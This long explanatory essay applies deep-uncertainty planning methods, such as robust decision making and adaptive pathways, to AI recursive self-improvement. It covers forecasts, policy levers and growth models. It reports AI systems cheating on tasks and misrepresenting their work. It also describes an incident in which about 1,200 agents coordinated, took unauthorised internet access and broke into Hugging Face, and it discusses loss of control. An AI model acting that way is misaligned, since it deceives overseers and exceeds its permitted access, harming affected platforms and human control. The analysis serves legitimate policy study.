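# Planning for recursive self-improvement with robust decision methods for deep uncertainty

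## Why self-improving AI is hard to plan for by forecasting

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about such machines in the 1950s and 1960s. Leading AI companies now pursue it openly, using their models to write code, run experiments and help train the next models.

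Recursive self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It can also continue without one. Engineers have long used better computer chips to design better chips, a similar loop, and this has never compressed years of chip progress into months.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the effective research workforce of the company that runs them, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The article focuses on software (algorithms, data and training methods) because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If AI systems reached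 expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies currently employ.

Several frictions could slow or stop recursive self-improvement. Ideas get harder to find, so each further advance takes more work. Experiments need computing power and data, which do not automatically increase with the number of researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Other steps are slow, and a single training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these frictions preliminary and mixed, and they have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

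The automation of AI development is well under way. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level. By August, the figure was 26%. Anthropic reported these numbers about itself, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how fast the work goes, since a laboratory that writes most of its code with AI may still be waiting for computing power. The systems also fail in ways that matter for research. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot do some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

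For governments, the difficulty is largely timing. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and Chan and colleagues warn that they would come too late if work on them began only after the capabilities had arrived. But starting early has drawbacks if the acceleration never comes. The obvious response is to ask forecasters whether it will.

### What forecasters expect, and their record so far

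*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, reviews the forecasts. Most of them are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters have worked on AGI for longer than on recursive self-improvement, a related question. The central estimates in the review for when AGI will arrive range from this decade into the next century.

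| Who or what produced the estimate | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Model based on computing power, 2020 | AGI | About 2050 |
| Later updates of such models | AGI | About 2030 |
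| Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Some heads of leading AI companies | Human-level AI | 2026 to 2029 |

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. The 2023 survey produced medians 69 years apart for two similar-sounding events. Metaculus has to define AGI narrowly enough for someone to rule on whether it has happened, which probably makes its forecast date earlier. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

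Experts are at least as divided about what happens after AI can do AI research. Some expect years of progress to fit into months or weeks, much of it inside laboratories where outsiders cannot observe it. Others expect a decade or more to pass between the full automation of AI research and systems far beyond human ability, because limited hardware, data or theory would slow progress. Forecasts are weakest on the speed of this progress, which a government needs to know to decide how fast its institutions must react.

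Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, because AGI by these definitions has not arrived. Accuracy on short-range, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy on long-range, vague ones. The best-known models came from single teams or individuals, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempts by outsiders to reproduce them or check them for errors. Modest changes in one input, an estimate of the brain's efficiency, can move some of the predicted dates by decades. The review therefore rates specific dates as a weak signal and the general movement towards earlier dates as a strong one. Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Investors who expect AGI soon put more money into AI, which may make AGI arrive sooner.

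Some shorter-range predictions can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. The largest miss was in pure mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about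 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Shifting expert forecasts a few years earlier would be too simple a correction, because the size of the error varies between groups and between tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Most of the people on Todd's panel expected less for the end of 2026 than AI had already achieved a year earlier. It would have been hard to know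 in advance which group to trust.

Some forecasts have also expected too much. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and superintelligence follows within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI software research was behind it, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of that speed-up for early 2025. Of the quantities they graded, this speed-up is the closest to recursive self-improvement. Todd and other forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or national income by now were right.

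A government that had relied on typical expert forecasts in early 2025 would have acted late, and one that took *AI 2027* literally would have acted early. Sarma and colleagues list possible harms of acting early, including rules that favour large incumbents over start-ups, barriers to open-source development and limits on defensive uses of AI. They add that even if the forecasts were accurate, an official who knew that an event had a 20% chance of happening would still not know whether a given policy would change that chance.

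### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

Planners in other fields call this situation deep uncertainty. It exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014), a paper from Delft University of Technology, define the term in nearly the same words.

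Ordinary risk is different. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it can set premiums from long records of how many usually do. Walker puts this statistical uncertainty at the second of four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the third level, a planner can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. Walker reserves "deep uncertainty" for the fourth, where people know only that they do not know. The three-part definition is more practical because a planner can check whether each part applies.

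People planning for recursive self-improvement lack an agreed model, firm probabilities and a shared way to value the outcomes. Experts disagree about whether research experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. Chan and colleagues say this is unclear, but that if experiments must grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The probabilities are also uncertain, because even researchers who accept the same model have to estimate its main inputs from short and patchy data, much of which is held inside AI companies. People also value the outcomes differently. Faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years, but it could also raise the risk that humans lose control of highly capable systems. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast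 but weigh security against innovation differently, a disagreement that better data would not settle.

Walker describes four ways to plan under such conditions. The first is to prepare for the worst case, which is expensive and doesn't rule out surprises. The second is to accept some damage and concentrate on recovering quickly. This works for many floods, but it is a poor basis for planning where the damage might include a permanent loss of human control over AI, which Chan and colleagues consider possible. The third is to look for a fixed plan that does tolerably well over a very wide range of conditions, and the fourth is to write a plan that changes as conditions change. Walker prefers a changing plan wherever uncertainty is deep, because any fixed plan depends on somebody's list of possible futures.

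### Predicting first, or choosing first

Policy analysts usually gather evidence, form a best estimate of the future and recommend the policy that does best in it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that this works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial, but say it can otherwise go wrong in two ways. The parties may argue about the projections and never get to the policies, or they may agree on a projection and adopt a policy that fails when events turn out differently.

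The alternative is to start with the candidate policies and search for futures in which they fail. A future here is one complete set of assumptions under which analysts test a policy. They run a model under hundreds or thousands of these sets, note where each policy succeeds and fails, and look for what the failures have in common. They consider probability late, if at all, by asking whether the conditions under which a policy fails are likely enough to worry about. Answering that question is easier than forecasting everything at the start.

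A forecast's conclusion can depend on a single convenient assumption. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The question was whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money or save it. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after an attack, which no one could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. Analysts at RAND let the compensation range from nothing to the whole of the uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The results depended most on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack causing more than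 $40 billion in losses. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee, but Lempert and colleagues work on the method themselves, so they are not neutral judges of how much the analysis influenced the vote.

The same change of order is possible with AI. Suppose a government is considering a rule that makes AI companies report once a year on how much of their research AI carries out. Under the usual approach, officials would first have to agree on when AI will do most of that research, and they probably wouldn't agree before the first report was due. Under the other approach, they would first ask in which futures an annual report would fail to do its job. It seems fairly clear that it would fail if a year's worth of progress happened in a few weeks, because the report would be long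 out of date. The officials could then discuss what more frequent reporting would cost, or what sign of acceleration should trigger it, without agreeing on when AI will do most of the research.

### The methods and where they come from

Robust decision making tests candidate policies against many futures, finds where they fail and improves them. It was developed at RAND, where *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that long-term analysts look for present actions that serve long-term interests instead of trying to predict the future. An early user was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water wholesaler whose 2005 plan had left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in 120 of them. A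 statistical search then showed that high costs arose from a combination of three conditions: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency had expected. A version of the plan that kept the same early investments, but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too wide, failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25.

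Robust decision methods rely on exploratory modelling, which means running models under many combinations of assumptions to see what could follow, without predicting what will. Steven Bankes, who co-wrote the 2003 book, developed the idea at RAND in the early 1990s. The analyst uses a model to work out what a set of assumptions implies, so the model can be useful even when nobody trusts it as a forecast. People who disagree can each put in their own assumptions and compare results. The weakness is that the analyst explores only what the model allows to vary, so if the model leaves out an important bottleneck, every run will leave it out too.

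Adaptive pathways come from Dutch water planning, where engineers must decide on flood defences and freshwater supply without knowing how the climate will change. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of policies with the conditions for moving from one to the next. In Walker's closely related method, dynamic adaptive planning, planners adopt a basic plan, write down how it might fail, and choose signposts, the indicators they will watch to learn whether the plan needs changing. For each signpost they set a trigger, the value at which a prepared action or a review begins. They prepare the actions beforehand, including the engineering studies and the political and financial groundwork. Walker reports that such planning has been used or tried in Dutch flood management, on the Thames Estuary, at airports and in road pricing.

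The American and Dutch traditions have since converged. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2019 handbook by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, presents both among five approaches and received funding from RAND, Delft University, Radboud University and the Dutch water institute Deltares. According to *Managing deep uncertainty*, an overview of the field, practitioners increasingly combine parts of several approaches to suit the case. There is less evidence on how much the methods improve decisions. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a chapter of the same handbook, Lempert (2019) lists more extensive evaluation of their impact and effectiveness among the remaining tasks.

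### How far the methods have reached AI

The proposal to apply these methods to AI dates from a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2022–2023), which introduced them to researchers in AI governance. The series recommends simulating how governments, companies and the public interact, and searching by computer for policies that hold up under many assumptions. It is a research proposal with rough sketches of models and no results. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) restates the general case for these methods in an age of rapid change, arguing about societal transformation as a whole that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

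In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to set up scenarios rather than to choose the best policy for one date. They prioritize investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise and the capacity to test AI systems. They also recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, for example when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they are wary of automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without prompting dramatic changes in policy. The recommendations come from a literature review that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised. The team did not test any policy in a model.

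Chan and colleagues reason similarly, though without naming the methods, when they say they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a completed robust decision study of AI self-improvement. The California water agency started with some advantages that such a study would lack: one plan, one body responsible for it, an existing modelling platform, and a cost limit above which its managers could agree that the plan had failed.

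## Framing the decision: who decides, what they can do and what counts as acceptable

Before a computer model of self-improving AI is any use, someone has to settle whose decision it is meant to inform and what would count as failure. Robust decision studies usually begin by sorting the problem into four parts, under the initials XLRM:

- X, the outside (or exogenous) uncertainties: things the decision-maker does not control that may determine whether a policy works.
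- L, the policy levers: actions the decision-maker could take in the near term, singly or in combination.
- R, the relationships: how levers and uncertainties together produce results, usually in the form of a computer model.
- M, the measures: the standards by which the decision-maker and other interested people judge those results.

RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* applied this frame to a dispute about economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. One camp expected catastrophe unless societies cut pollution at once, and the other expected human ingenuity to overcome almost any environmental limit. The analysts searched both camps' arguments for hidden assumptions, such as how fast economies would grow and how quickly innovation would reduce pollution per unit of output, and treated these as the outside uncertainties. For the relationships, they used a simple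 simulation with 43 adjustable inputs. At first the only lever was a pollution tax, but the analysts revisited the list as they worked and later added near-term emissions targets as a second lever.

They also counted future decision-makers among the uncertainties, because nobody today can control what later officials will know, want or be able to do. Likewise, a government can write an emergency plan for AI in 2026, but a different government may have to decide whether to use it.

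### The four parts for self-improving AI

Many of the outside uncertainties concern how AI research works. One is the returns to research effort, r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if it is 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values would mean acceleration, but only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. The frictions that might slow research, such as a shortage of computing power or data, are uncertain too. Other uncertainties concern how people will act, such as whether companies will report their progress accurately, whether courts will block a new rule, and whether foreign developers will speed up when domestic ones slow down.

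Governments have several options between a ban and doing nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that they consider standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, and outside testing of new systems before companies use them internally. Governments could also place auditors or supervisors inside companies, as regulators do in the nuclear and banking industries. Stronger measures include a limit on how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period and arrangements with data centres to pause particular research workloads. Governments can also prepare emergency plans and negotiate agreements with other countries.

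The relationships connect these lists to results. They include how much a cap on automated research would slow progress, and how long a company's report would take to reach an official with the power to act on it. Experts disagree about many of these relationships, so a study may need more than one model.

Some items are both levers and uncertainties. Policy lag, the time between reaching a trigger and the resulting action taking effect, depends partly on legislatures and courts that the decision-maker does not control. But a government can shorten it by passing a law and hiring staff beforehand. It makes sense to count this preparation as a lever and the remaining delay as an uncertainty.

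### Choosing the decision-maker

RAND's sustainability study had no particular decision-maker, though RAND imagined offering the results to gatherings such as United Nations summits. The study treated the world as a whole, so it left out how one region's policy might change another's. These simplifications were acceptable because RAND was demonstrating a method. A study of AI would have to include such interactions, because companies and countries speed up partly for fear of one another.

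A company deciding whether to let AI systems run most of its experiments controls how much computing power those systems get and how closely its staff check their work. It does not control whether a competitor lets AI systems run most of its own experiments next month. If both companies are based in the same country, that country's government can change the competitor's conduct with a rule. If the competitor is based abroad, its conduct is an outside uncertainty for the government too, unless the two governments reach an agreement.

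| Decision-maker | Main levers | Conduct of a rival company | Conduct of another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own research, safety checks and internal use of new models | Outside uncertainty | Outside uncertainty |
| National government | Reporting rules, audits, caps, emergency plans | Open to regulation at home, outside uncertainty abroad | Outside uncertainty |
| Group of states | Shared limits, inspections, exchange of incident reports | Open to regulation in member states | Open to agreement among members, outside uncertainty for the rest |

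Even a group of states would be uncertain about its own members. A member might sign an agreement and secretly break it, so Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verifying compliance.

Treating a rival's conduct as an outside uncertainty is a simplification, because the rival is also watching and may react to what the first country does. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse the choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Each side's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do. A robust decision study can partly account for this by varying how the rival responds as well as how fast it moves. In one future the rival slows down if the first country does, in another it carries on regardless, and in a third it takes the chance to get ahead. This approach will still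 miss bluffing and bargaining over several rounds.

The available information also depends on who is deciding. Sarma and colleagues divide their recommendations by actor partly for this reason. AI laboratories can monitor their own use of AI in research, while forecasting sites and research organisations have to track progress from outside. A company could immediately adopt a policy that depends on its internal figures, but a government would first need the power to obtain them.

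### Four things to measure

M, the measures used to judge outcomes, is probably the hardest part of the frame to fill in. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that an intelligence explosion could make more likely, and they also want policymakers to weigh the downsides of delaying progress.

Loss of control is the most severe of the harms. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them, and a badly aligned AI system could corrupt the systems it helps to build. Containment failed in 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated with one another, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government cannot wait until control is permanently lost to measure this risk, so it would have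 to track earlier indicators, such as how much automated research outsiders can check or how often systems escape their test environments.

Concentration of power is even harder to quantify. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, or a few people with secret access to the best systems might use them against existing institutions. Automating government work could also let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Some safeguards could increase this risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

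Misuse covers people using AI to help them carry out attacks, for example with biological weapons or computer viruses. The speed of progress matters because defence does not always keep up with attack. AI could speed up the design of both a dangerous virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

A slower pace would also delay benefits, which have to be weighed against these harms. If medical cures came later, some people would die before the cures reached them. A cap on automated research might therefore do well on control and misuse but badly on delay. It could do well or badly on power, depending on who administers it.

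### Sharing an analysis without sharing values

If an analyst combined the four results into a weighted sum, anyone who disagreed with the weights would have reason to reject the study, and people would start arguing over values before learning what the policies do.

RAND avoided this in the sustainability study by scoring every future in four ways. One score counted only income and life expectancy in rich countries, and a second counted them for the whole world. The other two added the condition of the environment to each of these. The choice of score mattered in some simulated futures, where people protected themselves from environmental damage but let the environment decline. Somebody who cared only about income might accept that outcome, while an environmentalist would be appalled. Both could use the same computer runs and judge the outcomes for themselves.

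The same approach would work for the government official and the venture capitalist who disagree about security and innovation. Analysts would run each policy through each future once and record loss of control, power, misuse and delay in separate columns. The official might look for policies that keep the first three harms low, and the venture capitalist for policies with little delay. They might find a policy that both can accept for different reasons. If not, they would at least know in which futures they disagree and how much delay is at stake. Lempert sees the method's ability to reflect several world views and ethical frameworks as one of its strengths.

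Separate measures do not remove the disagreement. A person who thinks any added risk of human extinction is worse than any delay will still reject policies that others find reasonable. Choosing the measures is also a value judgment, and the model limits which ones analysts can calculate. The sustainability analysts wanted to follow a United Nations index that includes education, but they left education out because their model could not represent it. An AI study could omit concentration of power for the same reason, since a model of research progress does not calculate who controls the results. Analysts would then need to assess it separately, perhaps with expert panels or war games, and report that assessment alongside the calculated measures.

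### Where routine development becomes self-improvement

A government that wants to regulate recursive self-improvement also has to say what the rule covers. If it covers any AI contribution to building better AI, it already applies to every leading AI company, even to engineers who use a coding assistant. Journalists and researchers often mean something narrower. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Under that definition, a company could automate nearly all its experiments and remain outside the rule as long as people directed them. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes AI researchers replacing human ones from a single AI redesigning itself while keeping its memories and goals. A rule written for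 the second case would miss the first, which could multiply the research workforce.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, began a project on recursive self-improvement in August 2026 with a grant of $875,000. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the term as an AI system improving its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. A model that only improves a company's billing software doesn't qualify, but somebody still has to decide how big a "meaningful" improvement is and how much of the work the AI must have done. According to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a single decisive breakthrough is unlikely. Improvements in models, tools and the ways of connecting them will add up, and nobody has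 yet agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

The institute's proposal concerns how developers configure a system. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish routine development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The same model can work as an assistant whose every change an engineer reviews, or run in a loop where it proposes changes, tests them and keeps the ones that work. A rule about configurations could restrict only the second use, while a rule based only on the model's capabilities would treat both the same.

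A more detailed scheme along these lines comes from China. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), a commentary on a business news site, sets out five levels:

1. Ordinary research assistance, with no extra restrictions.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, in isolation and with records of what the system did.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure, with limited access to resources and compulsory outside tests.
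4. Systems that do most of the research and development, under a special licence and continuous audit.
5. Full recursive self-improvement, with a ban in principle on unsupervised development and joint international assessment of any experiment.

The commentary also proposes splitting up the loop, so that the system making a change does not also judge it. This seems more practical than trying to recognise "true" self-improvement when it arrives, because obligations grow gradually. But officials would still have to sort companies into levels. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is well short of "most", and a company nearing the limit could add human approvals that nobody takes seriously.

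Developers take another approach and look at the effect on the speed of progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that several companies' safety policies already cover autonomous AI research. Google DeepMind's, for instance, covers models that can accelerate AI progress. Speed is closer to what makes planning difficult, but acceleration is visible only after it has begun, and usually to the company first.

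### An illustrative example with four policies

Suppose a national government has several leading AI companies in its territory, while others operate abroad. It has to choose a policy in December 2026. The example is illustrative, and its rules are simpler than any real government's would be. The choices are:

1. Leave the pace to the companies. The government makes no special preparations and starts work on safeguards only once an acceleration is obvious.
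2. Cap automated AI research at once. The government limits the computing power that each company may give to research that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. It builds other safeguards while the cap is in place.
3. Require reporting and prepare emergency plans. Companies regularly report how much research they have automated and how fast their systems are improving. Officials draft emergency measures, but the government still has to adopt them when the reports show an acceleration.
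4. Require reporting, prepare emergency plans and add a cap that starts at a trigger. The legislature passes the cap in advance, and it takes effect when a reported figure reaches a set value.

A policy meets the standard if safeguards are in force before AI progress reaches ten times today's pace. These safeguards are outside monitoring of automated research, trained staff who can interpret the results, and a legal power that officials can use immediately to pause the work. A written plan alone does not count. In futures where progress never reaches that pace, every policy meets the standard.

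With a numerical limit, planners don't have to say when an intelligence explosion begins, a question Chan and colleagues leave to future work. They estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At ten times that pace, it would double about every two weeks, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time. The choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary, though, and a government with slower institutions might choose five.

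The limit depends as much on the starting pace as on the multiple. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. If "today's pace" meant the pace before that acceleration, the limit would be only about five times the present pace. The example therefore fixes the starting point at December 2026. A real government would have trouble measuring even the pace at that date from outside, since Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from METR's published report.

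A policy can meet the standard by getting safeguards ready sooner or by slowing progress until they are ready. The standard favours the immediate cap because it does not count lost time. The cap could pass even if it delayed medical research for years in a future where AI progress was never going to accelerate. The example therefore also records, in a separate column, how many months of AI progress are lost under each policy.

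## Modelling self-improvement when experts disagree about the model

Whether a policy meets that standard depends on when AI progress reaches ten times its December 2026 pace, if it ever does. Estimating when requires a model, and experts disagree about which one to use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most described a similar route to automation, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects and finally runs whole ones. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The group was small and partly recruited through personal contacts, so it probably doesn't represent the whole field.

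An analyst who faces this disagreement can start with a very simple model and then change its assumptions one at a time.

### The simplest model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power. Economists who study innovation often assume that the growth rate of A rises with the amount of research labour, E, and falls as A itself rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues use this form in the supplement to their article:

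growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless labour increases.

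With human researchers, progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies the labour. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation, with c as a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

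How fast it speeds up depends on the gap between the two exponents. Call this gap k, so that k = λ − β = β(r − 1), and let g be the growth rate at the start. If the growth rate at some later time is G, then A rises by a fraction G per unit of time and A^k rises by a fraction kG. G is proportional to A^k, so G also rises by a fraction kG, which means that its rate of change is kG². It follows that 1/G falls at the constant rate k, from 1/g at the start to 1/g − kt after time t. Setting G equal to m × g gives the time until progress is m times as fast:

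t = (1 − 1/m) ÷ (k × g), for r above 1

Suppose β is 1 and g is 1.1 a year, so software efficiency triples every year. If r is 1.5, then k is 0.5, and the pace increases tenfold in 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 1.1), or about 1.6 years.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never (the pace halves in about 4.5 years) | – |
| 1.2 | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 100-fold |
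| 1.9 | 0.9 years | 13-fold |

The last column matters because r is unlikely to stay constant forever. Software will eventually run into computational and physical limits, and Chan and colleagues note that r must then fall below 1. At r = 1.9, A has to rise only 13-fold before progress is ten times as fast. At r = 1.2, it has to rise 100,000-fold, so there is much more room for the acceleration to falter first.

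This formula measures time from the point when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet, so a study of the four policies would need a separate assumption about when it will. The formula also assumes that the pace of progress at that point is still g. If replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions sped up progress immediately, a tenfold pace would come sooner.

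Chan and colleagues estimate that it would take about 17 months. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages for three areas of AI research, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before, and they add up the times for nine doublings. They start at one doubling every 4.5 months, which corresponds to a g of about 1.85 a year. The formula gives 15 months for these inputs, slightly less because the pace in the formula rises continuously, while Chan and colleagues hold it constant within each doubling.

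With the same exponents but g = 1.1, reaching a tenfold pace takes 25 months, so the starting pace can matter as much as r. The exponents also matter separately from r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that λ is at most 1 in the growth model this one comes from, because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, k would fall from 0.39 to 0.28, and the 15 months would become 21. So r alone shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

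### How large r might be

Researchers estimate r from periods when progress was roughly steady. If the growth rate of A stays constant while research labour grows, the gain from extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides an efficiency gain of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year and gets 1.07. The table lists this with the earlier estimates he collects and adds the time to reach a tenfold pace, again with β = 1 and g = 1.1.

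| Where the data came from | Central estimate of r | Range | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Efficiency of recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | About 12 years |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3.1 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.9 years |

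The 12-year figure means little, because A would have to rise about 200 trillion-fold first. Every range includes values above 1, but only the range for language models has no values below 1.

The true value may be lower than these estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power. Some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in very large training runs than in small ones. An estimate that credits all of this progress to software will overstate what software could do with fixed hardware.

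Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and leave out later improvements to the model and the tools around it. They may also undervalue better AI researchers by counting them only as more researchers. The measure of labour could be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues' figures rely on estimates for language models and computer vision that count the people who have published papers in a field, so the results depend on how the field is defined.

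The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power a trained model needs to run, which training efficiency does not directly measure. Tadepalli gives most weight to evidence on running models, which suggests that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a science test falls about threefold a year. But this evidence comes from a small set of openly available models, covers only April 2024 to November 2025, and has a 90% range from 1.5-fold to almost sevenfold.

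### When experiments need computing power

In the simple model, research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces E with a combination of labour and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can use one in place of the other.

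If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better designs or more careful use of small tests. The condition for an explosion is then the same as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

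A limit on research effort could still allow a brief acceleration. In a crude example with r = 1.5, research effort grows with A until it reaches five times today's level, then stops growing. The pace of progress would peak at about 2.2 times today's and then decline. It would never reach ten times today's pace, and all four of the government's policies would meet the standard.

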